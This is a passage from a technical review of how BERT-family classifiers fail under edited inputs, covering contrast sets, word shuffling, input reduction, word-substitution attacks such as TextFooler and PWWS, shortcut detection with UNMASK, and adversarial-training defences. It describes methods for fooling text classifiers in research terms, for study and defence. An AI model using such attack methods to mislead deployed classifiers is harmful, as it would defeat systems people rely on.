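People scored 94.3% on original IMDB reviews and 93.9% on edited ones, so the edited reviews were not simply harder to understand. BERT scored 93.8% on original reviews and 77.8% on edited ones. If the 93.8% also holds for the reviews that the experts edited, then BERT got the original right and the edited version wrong on about 16% of them. Since there are only two labels, BERT must have given both versions the same label in each of these cases, which makes each an obstinate error.

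The experts wrote these edits without consulting a model. The error rates therefore apply to edits that a person considered meaningful, whereas TextFooler's success rate applies to the most damaging edits a search could find. Gardner and colleagues point out that a low score on a contrast set can reveal a wrong decision rule, but a high score cannot confirm a right one, because nobody can write every relevant edit.

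### Shuffled words

A cruder test is to shuffle the words. Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020), in *Out of Order*, shuffled the words of one sentence in items that BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT classifiers had gotten right. Gupta, Kvernadze and Srikumar (2021), in *BERT & Family Eat Word Salad*, shuffled NLI hypotheses so that no two neighbouring words stayed together. Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021), in *UnNatural Language Inference*, made 100 shuffled versions of both premise and hypothesis, moving every word from its original place.

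| Experiment | Model | Task | Answers that stayed the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pham and colleagues | Average of BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT | Film-review sentiment | 84.0% |
| Pham and colleagues | Average of BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT | Duplicate questions | 83.2% |
| Pham and colleagues | Average of BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT | Judging grammar | 50.7% |
| Gupta and colleagues | RoBERTa | MNLI | 79.4% |
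| Sinha and colleagues | RoBERTa-large | MNLI | 70.7% |
| Sinha and colleagues | DistilBERT | MNLI | 77.5% |

For duplicate questions, "not duplicate" is a sensible response to a shuffled sentence, and it was the right answer for half of the original pairs. Even if the models kept all of those answers, they must also have kept "duplicate" for about two thirds of the other half. The grammar task is the exception because shuffling usually makes a sentence ungrammatical, so a model that always answers "ungrammatical" is mostly correct even though it scores 50%.

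Gupta and colleagues ruined MNLI inputs in nine ways, including deletions and random replacements. On average, BERT kept its original prediction for 67.1% of the inputs and RoBERTa for 71.7%.

Sinha and colleagues give more prominence to the finding that, for 98.7% of MNLI examples, RoBERTa correctly labeled at least one of the 100 shuffled versions. This figure means little, because a model guessing at random among three labels would be right at least once in 100 attempts with probability $1 - (2/3)^{100}$, which is practically 1. The 70.7% in the table, an average over shuffled versions of examples that RoBERTa originally got right, is much more informative.

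### Does shuffled text have a correct answer?

A prediction is an obstinate error only if the correct label has changed, and scrambled text may have no correct label. Sinha and colleagues call NLI "technically undefined" on such text, and Gupta and colleagues define their edits as ones that leave no label applicable. An NLI model still has to output one of its three labels. Keeping the old one may be the best guess rather than a mistake, because readers can sometimes work out what a jumbled sentence meant.

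Gupta and colleagues reply that a reliable model should at least be unsure, but RoBERTa's average confidence on the ruined MNLI inputs was 94.6%. When they asked crowd workers to reconstruct and label such inputs, the workers were right 35% of the time, compared with 77% for intact inputs. In Sinha and colleagues' study, two NLI experts scored 58% and 38% on 200 shuffled pairs. RoBERTa had labelled all 200 correctly, but the researchers had chosen only pairs it got right, so the comparison is biased in the model's favour.

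The reply is a fair criticism of the models' overconfidence, but overconfidence is not a shortcut, and it is easy to reduce. Gupta and colleagues added a fourth label, "invalid", and trained RoBERTa on ruined inputs. The model then recognised 97.1% of them, while its accuracy on normal MNLI pairs fell from 87.3% to 85.4%. *Towards preserving word order importance through Forced Invalidation* (2023) reports that BERT-based models trained this way also became less prone to shortcuts in NLI. These models can evidently detect word order, but ordinary fine-tuning does little to make them use it.

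Some experiments avoid the objection by testing on text that has a correct label. Gupta and colleagues trained RoBERTa only on shuffled film-review sentences and tested it on normal ones. It scored 92.0%, compared with 94.0% after ordinary training, so most of that test set can be solved without word order. Pham and colleagues swapped two nouns, which usually keeps a sentence grammatical. RoBERTa correctly classified a passage about Phillips managing the Apollo programme as answering a question about how long Phillips managed the Apollo missions. After the swap, the question was how long Apollo managed the Phillips missions, and RoBERTa gave the same classification with 99% confidence.

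Pham and colleagues also looked for the cue behind such answers. RoBERTa's standard version has 144 attention heads, which are separate attention operations spread over 12 layers. In 15 of them, the strongest links joined similar words in the question and the passage, such as "manage" and "managed". On questions the model had answered correctly, disabling those 15 heads lowered accuracy from 100% to 75.5%, while disabling 15 random heads lowered it only to 97.0%. This is much better evidence of a shortcut than a stable answer alone, because it identifies the cue and shows that the model uses it. Matching words is a sensible first step in finding an answer, but it becomes a shortcut when the model relies on the match alone, as with the Apollo question.

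Insensitivity to word order also depends on the task. Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, pre-trained RoBERTa on shuffled sentences. Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022), in *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*, compared these models with normally trained ones. The shuffled models scored an average of 3.3 points lower on GLUE, a collection of tasks that includes MNLI, and 8.1 points lower on a group of tasks that depend more on context, such as deciding who "he" is in "Sid explained his theory to Mark but he couldn't convince him."

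### Removing words until almost nothing is left

*Input reduction*, a method from Feng, Wallace and colleagues' *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (2018), shortens a text instead of scrambling it. It ranks words by importance much as TextFooler does, but starts with the least important. It deletes that word, ranks the rest again, and repeats for as long as the prediction stays the same.

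Feng and colleagues did not test BERT. Their older SNLI model kept its answers when its hypotheses were cut to 1.5 words on average. A question-answering model gave the same answer when a question about what Tesla spent Astor's money on was cut to "did", and its confidence rose from 78% to 91%. People given the reduced SNLI hypotheses were right on only 27.7% of entailment items, down from 76.4% with the full hypotheses. They were still right on 60.6% of contradictions, so some of the remaining words must have hinted at the label. Feng and colleagues attribute the models' behavior to overconfidence on inputs unlike the training data, rather than to shortcuts.

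In *On the Transferability of Minimal Prediction Preserving Inputs in Question Answering*, Longpre, Lu and DuBois (2020) reduced SQuAD questions to short versions that preserved BERT's prediction. The average question shrank from 11.5 tokens to 2.3, and in 85% of cases BERT was more confident about the reduced question than the full one. They report that 40% of the reduced questions were empty, so BERT gave the same answer from the paragraph alone.

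Longpre and colleagues argue against reading this as a shortcut learned from SQuAD. Clues left by the makers of one dataset should not help a model trained on another, so they reduced questions with a model trained on one dataset and gave them to models trained on others. The reduced questions closed 46.6% of the performance gap between questions cut at random to the same length and full questions. This is evidence against quirks of a single dataset as the explanation, but it doesn't rule out a shortcut that many question-answering datasets share, such as picking the most prominent name or date in the paragraph.

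The earlier objection also applies here, since "did" has no correct answer. Input reduction shows that the model did not need most of the question to give its answer, but not, by itself, that it would answer a different, meaningful question wrongly.

### Reducing one failure can increase the other

Training a model to ignore small edits could also teach it to ignore edits that change the meaning. Chen and colleagues tested this on MNLI with two attacks. One replaced words with near-synonyms to change BERT's answer. The other replaced a single word with an antonym and succeeded if the answer stayed the same. They compared ordinary training with three alternatives: training on examples from the A2T attack; SAFER, which randomly swaps in similar words during training; and their own method, which uses both synonyms and antonyms.

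| BERT's training | Accuracy | Success of synonym attack | Success of antonym attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.0% | 36.6% | 57.5% |
| A2T examples | 84.4% | 21.7% | 56.5% |
| SAFER | 83.8% | 10.6% | 63.3% |
| Synonyms and antonyms | 84.7% | 25.7% | 34.3% |

SAFER gave the best protection against synonym swaps, but it also made BERT more likely to keep its prediction when an edit changed the meaning. Chen and colleagues explain this by a mismatch between distance and meaning. In the model's representation, several synonym swaps can move a text further from the original than one antonym does. A model that learns to keep its prediction the same over that whole distance will also keep it for the antonym. SAFER's word lists may have contributed too, because its "synonyms" came from ordinary GloVe vectors, not counter-fitted ones, and may have included some antonyms.

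This trade-off does not always occur. A2T training reduced fickle errors in BERT without increasing obstinate ones, and SAFER had no significant effect on MNLI when the attack added or removed negation instead of using antonyms. The antonym figures overstate the number of real errors because swapping in an antonym can leave the correct label unchanged. For example, if an edit changes the weather from great to bad but the speaker still proposes going out, a hypothesis about outdoor activities may still follow.

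A low attack success rate can be misleading on its own. Attacks on a classifier that labels every review positive have a success rate of 0%, because no edit can change its prediction. A model that uses a shortcut, such as predicting "contradiction" whenever the hypothesis contains "not", would also look robust on those pairs, because TextFooler can't replace "not".

*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) proposes a measure that covers both failures, for encoders that turn a text $x$ into a vector $E(x)$. It needs a list of edits that preserve the meaning, $G_{\text{inv}}$, and a list of edits that change it, $G_{\text{sig}}$:

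$$\Delta^2(x) = \min_{x' \in G_{\text{sig}}(x)} \lVert E(x') - E(x) \rVert^2 \;-\; \max_{x' \in G_{\text{inv}}(x)} \lVert E(x') - E(x) \rVert^2$$

The score is positive only if every meaning-changing edit on the list moves the vector further than every harmless edit does. An encoder that gives all texts the same vector is perfectly stable but scores zero.

Other recent tests still measure only fickleness. *perturber* (2026), a tool for testing language models on multiple-choice questions, makes only edits meant to preserve the meaning, so it can't detect obstinate errors. Its results do show that accuracy can hide fickleness. Swapping in easily confused words changed about fifty of each model's answers, but accuracy stayed almost the same because new errors and accidental corrections cancelled out.

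*Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!* (2025) studies natural edits that improve or damage the passages behind SQuAD questions. The edits lowered the F1 score, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, by 0.2% to 1.4% across four versions of BERT. Copy-editing sometimes caused errors, while vandalism sometimes helped a model find the right answer. Damaging a passage does not necessarily change the correct answer. A vandal may leave the one relevant sentence intact, in which case the model should keep its answer.

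## When does a successful attack show reliance on a shortcut?

A model with a shortcut may change an answer it should keep or keep an answer it should change. Reasoning backwards, from the error to the shortcut, is harder. Suppose an attacker edits one feature of a text and the model's answer becomes wrong. The error shows reliance on a shortcut only if four premises hold:

1. The edit left the correct answer unchanged.
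2. The edited feature caused the change in prediction.
3. The training data ties that feature to a label for a reason that has nothing to do with the task.
4. The model also uses the feature on ordinary inputs.

A change to a director's name could satisfy all four conditions. Suppose the name is the only thing changed in a favourable review, leaving the opinion the same, and BERT's prediction switches to negative. If most training reviews with the new name are negative, and BERT also tends to misclassify unedited favourable reviews that mention it, the case for a shortcut is strong. An attack success rate doesn't show whether any of these conditions are met.

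### How an attack can succeed without a shortcut

A successful attack does not show reliance on a shortcut if the edit changed the correct answer. Jin and colleagues say that TextFooler preserves meaning and the labels people would choose, but changing "kid" to "girl" in an NLI hypothesis can change the correct label from entailment to neutral. A model that then predicts neutral has made no error.

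The edited feature may not be what changed the prediction. In the invented review from earlier, the prediction changed when "cunning" replaced "clever", but only after "tremendous" had lowered the model's confidence. Even a single swap removes one word and adds another, so the change may be due to the loss of "clever" or the presence of "cunning". Deleting the word, or trying other words in its place, helps tell these possibilities apart. Added words need a similar control, such as the random words that Verma and Agarwal tried.

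An attack can succeed even if the training data contains no misleading correlation for the model to learn, as with the diacritics added to Arabic tweets. In other cases the correlation exists for a good reason. "Superb" appears in positive reviews because it is praise, so a model that misclassifies a review when the word is removed is fragile but isn't relying on a shortcut.

Finally, the model may respond to the feature only in strange text. Real reviews don't begin with "zoning tapping fiennes", and a model's response to such a string may have no bearing on how it classifies normal reviews. One way to avoid this problem is to start from errors on ordinary text. In *XAI-Attack*, Bayer, Neiczer and colleagues (2024) run a DistilBERT classifier on texts kept out of training and use an explanation method such as LIME to find the word that contributed most to each error. LIME removes words from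 a text, observes how the predictions change and fits a simple model to estimate each word's contribution. The researchers then put the word in front of texts that the classifier had got right, to see whether it causes new errors.

One of Bayer and colleagues' examples is "like", which a sentiment model may count as praise even where it means "similar to". "Enjoy" is harder to judge because it misleads the model in "Hard to say who might enjoy this" but is usually good evidence of a positive opinion. Bayer and colleagues therefore offer a filter that drops any word that also supports correct predictions. The filter protects useful words like "enjoy", but it could also discard real shortcuts, because a shortcut will support many correct predictions if the held-out texts have the same biases as the training data.

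### Are the replacement words just rare?

Attacks may work because they replace common words with words that are rare in the model's training data. Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues (2020), in *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples*, ran four attacks on a RoBERTa sentiment classifier and counted how often the original and replacement words occurred in its training data. The table gives their results on IMDB, where RoBERTa's accuracy before the attacks was 93.4%. The frequencies are geometric means, converted from the logarithms in the paper, and exclude replacement words that never occur in the training data.

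| Attack | Typical frequency of old words | Typical frequency of new words | Accuracy after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random WordNet synonyms | 2,000 | 81 | 87.3% |
| Most damaging WordNet synonyms | 2,000 | 81 | 41.5% |
| Genetic attack | 665 | 55 | 47.7% |
| PWWS | 992 | 148 | 41.0% |

All four attacks replaced words with much rarer ones, but the first two rows show that rarity alone has little effect on accuracy. Both of those attacks picked the words to replace at random, drew on the same lists of synonyms, and used about equally rare replacements. One lowered accuracy by about six points, while the other lowered it by about 52 because it chose the synonym that most reduced RoBERTa's confidence.

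Mozes and colleagues also tried to undo the attacks by replacing rare words with more common words of similar meaning. This raised RoBERTa's accuracy on the PWWS texts from 41.0% to 75.4%. In one example, PWWS had changed "a smart sweet and playful romantic comedy" to "a impertinent odoriferous and playful romantic comedy", and the repair restored both original words and the positive prediction. But changing "impertinent" back to "smart" also restores the praise, so the repair would have worked whether the problem was an unfamiliar word or a changed meaning. The higher accuracy therefore doesn't prove that rarity caused the errors.

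A more direct test is to allow only replacements as common as the originals. In preliminary experiments, Mozes and colleagues found that this rule greatly weakened the attacks, though it also reduced the number of candidate replacements. Another useful test would be to compare damaging and harmless synonyms of equal rarity by counting how often each occurs with each label in the training data. If the damaging ones usually occurred with the wrong label, rarity and shortcuts would both help explain the attack's success. A word with only three training examples can easily have the same label in all three by chance, and a model may learn that pattern.

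### Do the altered texts lie outside familiar territory?

A broader explanation is that attacks produce inputs unlike anything in the training data. BERT represents text as vectors in a space with hundreds of dimensions, but natural text may occupy only a small part of it, called a *manifold*. On this view, a model works well near the manifold and unpredictably away from it.

Nguyen and Luu (2022), in *Textual Manifold-based Defense Against Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, tested this on IMDB. They took the vector that BERT produces for a whole text and trained a second network to generate realistic vectors of the same kind. For any text with vector $t$, they searched for a similar generated vector $\hat t$ and measured the distance between the two:

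$$d(t) = \lVert t - \hat t \rVert_2$$

A large distance suggests that a text lies off the manifold. Texts altered by BERT-Attack had clearly larger distances than unaltered texts. When the same share of words was replaced with random synonyms, the distances were nearly the same as for unaltered texts, so replacing words is not enough to move a text off the manifold. The pattern also held for RoBERTa and XLNet.

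When Nguyen and Luu gave the classifier the nearby generated vector instead of the original, BERT's accuracy under BERT-Attack rose from 1.0% to 33.7%, with no loss on ordinary reviews. This supports the idea that position matters, but distance could be a result of the attack rather than the cause of the error. BERT-Attack stops as soon as the prediction changes, so many of its texts may lie just across the boundary between positive and negative, where there are few clear-cut natural reviews. Any edit that moved them there would produce a large distance, whether or not it used a shortcut.

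The finding still matters for the fourth premise, because if a model misbehaves mainly on unusual inputs, its errors there are weak evidence of the rules it applies to normal ones. *Masked Language Model Based Textual Adversarial Example Detection* (2023) uses the same idea to detect attacks, on the reasoning that a detector only has to distinguish texts on the manifold from texts off it.

### Predictive but fragile features

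In image recognition, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues offered a third explanation in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). They altered images so that a network gave a wrong label, relabelled each image with that wrong answer and trained a new network on the result. The new training set looked entirely mislabelled to people, but the new network did much better than chance on ordinary, correctly labelled images. The small alterations must therefore have contained patterns that help to predict the labels of ordinary images, even though people cannot see these patterns and an attacker can easily change them.

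This explanation overlaps with shortcuts, but a feature that is easy to change can still be relevant to the correct answer. A faint texture that occurs mostly in pictures of dogs, but does not make anything a dog, is a spurious feature, and a rule that uses it is a shortcut. The word "superb" is also fragile, because an attacker can remove it in one step, but it is good evidence that a review is positive.

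The idea carries over to text only in part. A classifier can pick up weak statistical patterns in wording, as with "for" and "to" in SNLI. But readers can see every word, and a word swap may change the meaning, whereas the image alterations were too small for that. *Improving the Adversarial Robustness of NLP Models by Information Bottleneck* (2022) applies the idea to BERT by adding a layer that limits how much information reaches the classifier. Accuracy on texts altered by TextFooler rose from 2.7% to 37.1%. The method is based on the assumption that the layer filters out fragile features and keeps robust ones. The gain is consistent with that assumption, but it does not show that the information removed was predictive, which was the point of the image experiment.

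### Looking for label-tied words in the model's decisions

Some researchers first identify words that occur mostly with one label, then test whether the model relies on them. Du, Yan and colleagues (2022), in *Less Learn Shortcut*, studied Chinese question matching, where a model decides whether two questions mean the same thing. They called a word *biased* if it occurred in at least three training pairs and at least 80% of those pairs had the same label. For instance, the Chinese word for "handy" occurred in 35 pairs, 33 of which were labeled as matches. About 41% of the training pairs contained at least one biased word.

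Chinese versions of BERT and RoBERTa, and a similar model called ERNIE, learned the pairs with biased words faster than the rest. Du and colleagues then ranked words by their LIME contributions. On two of three test sets, biased words ranked among the top four about 80% of the time, far more often than random words did. To see whether the words also pushed predictions towards their usual label, they compared how often a model predicted a label $c$ with how often $c$ was correct:

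$$T_c = \frac{\text{number of pairs predicted as } c}{\text{number of pairs labelled } c}$$

On one test set, $T$ for "match" was 26% higher on average for pairs in which a word tied to "match" contributed most than for all pairs with such words. The effect was smaller or absent in some other comparisons. For words tied to "no match", $T$ dropped slightly on one test set. Du and colleagues attribute this drop to a second shortcut, in which models tend to predict "match" when two questions share many words. Among pairs that differed by at most one edit, BERT's $T$ for "no match" was 0.74 overall and 0.83 when a biased word contributed most. The biased words apparently offset some of the effect of the shared words.

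This is closer to evidence of a shortcut than an attack success rate, because it uses ordinary test pairs and predicts the direction of the errors. It has two weaknesses. A word with only three occurrences counts as biased if all three have the same label. With this dataset's mix of labels, that would happen by chance more than a quarter of the time. Also, choosing pairs where a word contributed most to the prediction may favour those where the model predicted the word's usual label, which would raise $T$ automatically.

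Du and colleagues also gave training pairs with biased words less weight. BERT's accuracy on a set of deliberately difficult question pairs rose from 68.0% to 69.2%. For a BERT trained on SNLI, accuracy on HANS rose from 57.7% to 59.3%. In MNLI, only 0.25% of the training pairs contained biased words, and the method had almost no effect. HANS shows that a model trained on MNLI can still have strong shortcuts, but they mostly involve patterns larger than one word.

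### Which important words do people consider spurious?

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models*, tried to separate spurious words from genuine ones. Their method has three steps:

1. It uses BERT's attention to find the words that seem most important to its predictions.
2. It compares two datasets for the same task. "Great" should matter in reviews of both films and restaurants, while "Spielberg" should matter only in film reviews.
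3. It replaces each remaining word with near-synonyms and keeps the word as a suspected shortcut if BERT's accuracy changes enough.

The third step relies on the assumption that swapping in a synonym has a larger effect when the original word is spurious than when it is genuine. This is close to the inference many people draw from TextFooler, and the step uses the same word vectors and similarity threshold (0.5) as TextFooler. In one kitchen-product review, changing "bread" to "loaf" switched BERT's prediction from negative to positive.

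Wang and colleagues showed crowd workers the suspected words with sample sentences and asked whether each word determined the sentiment. They counted a word as a true shortcut if the workers said no. The table gives the share of true shortcuts among the top 50 words after each step.

| Dataset | Important words | After comparing datasets | After synonym swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences | 2% | 4% | 32% |
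| Yelp | 18% | 30% | 56% |
| Amazon kitchen products | 78% | 100% | 100% |

Synonym swaps clearly helped identify shortcuts in film and restaurant reviews, but workers still judged 68% of the suspected words in film reviews to be real evidence of sentiment. Sensitivity to synonyms is therefore useful for choosing which words to investigate, but it is weak evidence that a word is a shortcut. The workers' judgements are also open to question, since the shortcuts they confirmed in film reviews include "recycled", which can be a criticism of a plot.

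The method did better where the researchers knew the shortcut in advance. They used biographies of surgeons and physicians from a dataset that other researchers had skewed so that gender predicted the occupation. Of 12 gendered words, such as "she" and "ms.", the method ranked six in its top ten and nine in its top 50. By contrast, removing confirmed shortcuts from the review data changed accuracy on other kinds of review by less than 1.5 points. Either the models did not rely on these words much, or other words could take their place.

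### UNMASK: from a correlation to an experiment on the model

*UNMASK* searches for correlations and then directly tests whether the model relies on them. In its main experiment, GPT-4o first reads 5,000 MNLI training pairs in small batches, without the labels, and proposes surface patterns that seem irrelevant to the task. It writes each pattern as a short piece of code that returns true or false, such as a check for "no", "not" or "never" in the hypothesis. Of 625 proposals, 172 remained after the method repaired faulty code and merged duplicates.

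The method then uses a statistical test to look for patterns that occur unusually often with one label. It tests each pattern on one part of the data and again on another, which removes many chance findings. It keeps the ten highest-scoring patterns.

Next, the method tests the model on real training pairs that contain a pattern but have a different label from the usual one for that pattern. The pattern passes if the model predicts the usual label more often on these pairs than on pairs without the pattern. All ten patterns passed for both BERT and RoBERTa.

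Such a difference could have another cause, so the last stage is an experiment. GPT-4o rewrites a pair to remove the pattern while keeping the correct label. The code checks that the pattern is gone, and another language model, Qwen3-32B, labels the new pair without seeing the intended answer. If either check fails, GPT-4o tries again. For an original pair $x$, a rewritten pair $x'$ and the pattern's usual label $y_k$, the shift is

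$$\Delta p = p(y_k \mid x') - p(y_k \mid x).$$

If the model relies on the pattern, removing it should lower the probability of $y_k$. *UNMASK* counts a pattern as confirmed if the average drop is more than three percentage points and statistically significant. The table gives the results from three training runs. The odds ratio compares the odds of the label with and without the pattern. The shifts are apparently BERT's, since they are too large to be RoBERTa's on the patterns that were not confirmed for that model.

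| Pattern | Usual label | Odds ratio | Average shift, in points | Confirmed for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Entailment | 3.5 | −15.0 | Both |
| Shared words exceed half the length of the shorter text | Entailment | 3.2 | −13.2 | Both |
| Shared words exceed 40% of all distinct words | Entailment | 3.1 | −11.4 | Both |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | Neutral | 3.3 | −11.1 | Both |
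| Negation word in hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.9 | −7.9 | Both |
| Word such as "never" or "nothing" in only one of the texts | Contradiction | 5.6 | −8.6 | Both |
| Word such as "is" or "there" in premise, "no" or "none" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.4 | −6.8 | BERT |
| "And", "but" or "however" in premise, "never" or "always" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 3.4 | −6.7 | BERT |
| Absolute words in both texts, negative in only one | Contradiction | 8.1 | −10.1 | BERT |
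| "Always", "all" or "every" in premise, "never", "none" or "no" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.0 | −7.4 | Neither |

*UNMASK* confirmed nine patterns for BERT and six for RoBERTa, including the word-overlap and negation cues that researchers already knew about. The pattern with the strongest correlation was the only one that failed the test for both models, so the size of a correlation is not a reliable guide to how much a model uses it. That failure is weak evidence, though, because the test had only 27 usable pairs. BERT may use this pattern too, since the average shift of 7.4 points was larger than for two of the confirmed patterns.

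### How clean are the edits?

One person checked 50 of the rewritten NLI pairs and found five that no longer clearly had the original label. Most of these errors moved a pair from entailment or contradiction towards neutral. When the correct label changes, a good model should give the old label a lower probability, and that drop looks the same as reliance on the pattern. If the label changed in one pair out of ten and the old label's probability fell by 80 points each time, the average shift would be eight points, about as large as several of the shifts in the table.

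RoBERTa's results make it less likely that changed labels explain BERT's shifts on the patterns that *UNMASK* confirmed only for BERT. Both models received the same rewritten pairs, and RoBERTa, which is more accurate on MNLI, should have responded to changed labels at least as well as BERT. Its predictions did not shift reliably on these patterns, so the edits alone probably did not cause BERT's shifts.

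The paper acknowledges that an edit cannot keep everything else fixed. Patterns often occur together and the method removes them together, so the measured shift is an upper limit on what one pattern contributes. In one example, GPT-4o changed a hypothesis about Nepal's temples from "no one knows this construction style" to "this construction style is unknown", which removed four patterns at once. It also replaced "neither" with "cannot", which is not in the code's list of negation words. The pair still contains a negation, so if BERT responds to "cannot" as it does to "not", the measured shift could also be too small.

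The method can only test patterns that fit into a short true-or-false check. It would miss a shortcut based on topic or writing style.

### Sentiment words and insults

*UNMASK* did not confirm any shortcuts in sentiment classification. In each of two film-review datasets, it found ten groups of words, such as "superb", "excellent" and "wonderful", that strongly predicted the label. For the 13 groups with enough examples to test, removing the words shifted BERT's probabilities by an average of 0.3 points on short reviews and 0.7 points on IMDB. *UNMASK* explains that, unlike word overlap, which does not make a hypothesis follow from its premise, sentiment words are part of what makes a review positive or negative.

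The explanation of why these words correlate with the labels is right, but it does not fully explain the small shifts. GPT-4o had to keep each review's label, so when it removed "superb", the rest of the review still had to be positive. BERT may have relied on another word of praise. The result shows that BERT seldom needs these particular words, but not whether it understands the opinion or just adds up the remaining praise. The test also used only one training run.

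The average shift can be small even though TextFooler succeeds on the same kind of reviews, because *UNMASK* measures the effect of a typical careful edit, while TextFooler searches many edits for a harmful one. The random and damaging synonyms in Mozes and colleagues' study differed in the same way.

Results on toxic comments show that the experiment cannot distinguish spurious features from genuine ones. *UNMASK* confirmed ten patterns for both models on CivilComments, a collection of online comments. Removing words for racial or ethnic groups lowered BERT's probability of "toxic" by 48.5 points in one run. These words look like a shortcut, because mentioning a group does not make a comment toxic. But the largest shift, 66.8 points, came from removing insults such as "idiot" and "stupid", which can make a comment toxic. The experiment showed that the model used both kinds of word, but deciding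 which use is a shortcut requires a judgement about the task.

### Retraining without the confirmed patterns

If the patterns are shortcuts, training BERT not to rely on them should improve its accuracy on HANS. The most effective method in *UNMASK* trains BERT together with a simple model that sees only the confirmed patterns. The method combines the two models' predictions, so BERT gains little by learning what the patterns already predict. It also reweights training examples to weaken the link between each pattern and its usual label. The table shows accuracy on HANS, averaged over three runs.

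| HANS items | BERT | BERT, retrained | RoBERTa | RoBERTa, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 52.4% | 65.0% | 74.5% | 78.6% |
| Non-entailment, lexical overlap | 9.5% | 55.5% | 80.5% | 90.2% |
| Non-entailment, subsequence | 1.4% | 19.3% | 30.2% | 39.8% |
| Non-entailment, constituent | 5.3% | 34.7% | 40.7% | 55.2% |

BERT improved by 12.6 points overall and lost at most 1.2 points on MNLI. It still got most of the non-entailment items wrong, and its score on the lexical-overlap items varied widely between runs.

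The improvement supports the diagnosis less firmly than it seems to. For comparison, a similar retraining method used only single words with high mutual information, which cannot represent the overlap between two sentences. It still raised BERT's accuracy on the lexical-overlap items to about 40%, though in a single run, so retraining can evidently help with overlap without targeting it. The size of the measured shifts also did not reliably predict accuracy on HANS. One method reduced the shifts by 62% and raised accuracy to 56.8%, while another reduced them by 52% and raised it to 63.8%.

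### "Nobody" and "impertinent"

Adding the trigger word "nobody" made older SNLI models label almost every entailment example as a contradiction. The weakest point in treating this as evidence of a shortcut is the assumption that the correct label stays the same, because a reader might take "nobody" as a denial. Trigger words such as "tv" avoid this problem.

The evidence about cause is better, because the attack adds only one word and the model's wrong answers are overwhelmingly the label that word predicts. The training data also contains the association that a shortcut requires, since "nobody" is more strongly associated with contradiction than any other word in SNLI hypotheses. Part of that association is legitimate, because denying that anyone is present often contradicts a caption about people. The rest arose because the workers who wrote the hypotheses rarely used "nobody" in true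 ones.

To check whether a model relies on "nobody" in ordinary examples, a researcher could pair the premise "The street is completely empty" with the hypothesis "Nobody is in the street". The correct answer is entailment, so a model that often answers "contradiction" to such pairs is using the word as a shortcut. *UNMASK* found that BERT and RoBERTa trained on MNLI rely on similar words, but its list of negation words does not include "nobody". The case that the older SNLI models use this shortcut is strong, though it lacks this check. The case for BERT depends partly on assuming that it treats "nobody" like those other words.

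The change from "smart" to "impertinent" in the romantic-comedy review may have removed some of the praise, because "impertinent" is a synonym of "smart" only in the sense of "cheeky". "Playful" still suggests a favourable review, but the correct label is less certain than before. The cause of the changed prediction is also uncertain, because PWWS replaced "sweet" with "odoriferous" as well. RoBERTa may have reacted to either new word, to both, or to the loss of the two old ones. Its confidence in "negative" was only 56.3%, which could mean that few useful cues were left.

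The attack also gives no reason to think that the training data misled the model. "Smart" is associated with positive reviews because it is usually praise. "Impertinent" may be too rare to have a clear association with either label. If so, the model failed to handle an unusual word, or perhaps responded reasonably to a less favorable review. The result would instead suggest a shortcut if "impertinent" occurred mostly in negative training reviews and RoBERTa also labeled unedited reviews negative when they praised a film's "impertinent wit".

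## Do defences against attacks also remove shortcuts?

If attacks on BERT succeed because the model relies on shortcuts, a defence that stops the attacks should also raise the model's accuracy on tests such as HANS, and training that removes shortcuts should make the model harder to attack. If fixing one problem does not help with the other, the two probably have different causes. But some defences could not remove a shortcut even in principle, so it matters how each one works.

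### Adversarial training in embedding space

Adversarial training builds the attacker's search into fine-tuning, but it searches over small changes to BERT's word-piece vectors instead of over words. Li, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Searching for an Effective Defender*, write the objective as

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon}\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(X+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

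Here $X$ contains the vectors for the text $x$, $\delta$ is a change to them, $y$ is the correct label and $\mathcal{L}$ is the error. The inner part finds the change of size at most $\epsilon$ that increases the error most. The outer part adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to reduce the error under that change. The search for $\delta$ follows the gradient in several steps of length $\alpha$, pulling $\delta$ back within the limit whenever its size exceeds $\epsilon$.

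FreeLB, a well-known version, also uses the gradients from every step to update the model's parameters. SMART, another version, keeps the ordinary training error and adds a penalty:

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon}\; \ell_s\big(f_\theta(X+\delta),\,f_\theta(X)\big)$$

The function $\ell_s$ measures how much two predictions differ. This penalty does not use the correct label, so it rewards a stable answer even when the answer is wrong.

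Li, Xu and colleagues compared defences for BERT under the same limits on the attacker, who could change at most 30% of the words in an AG News story and 10% in an IMDB review. They also tried FreeLB++, a version of FreeLB without the size limit $\epsilon$. After $t$ steps the change can be as large as $t\alpha$, so more steps mean a wider search. The table gives BERT's accuracy on ordinary texts and after TextFooler's attack.

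| Defence | AG News, ordinary | AG News, attacked | IMDB, ordinary | IMDB, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5% | 19.1% | 92.1% | 10.3% |
| Training on attacked texts | 94.4% | 38.6% | 91.9% | 19.0% |
| FreeLB | 94.7% | 31.6% | 93.0% | 29.4% |
| FreeLB++ | 95.1% | 51.5% | 93.2% | 45.3% |
| SAFER (random synonyms) | 94.3% | 31.8% | 91.5% | 39.5% |
| RanMASK (random blanks) | 91.7% | 37.9% | 92.3% | 22.0% |

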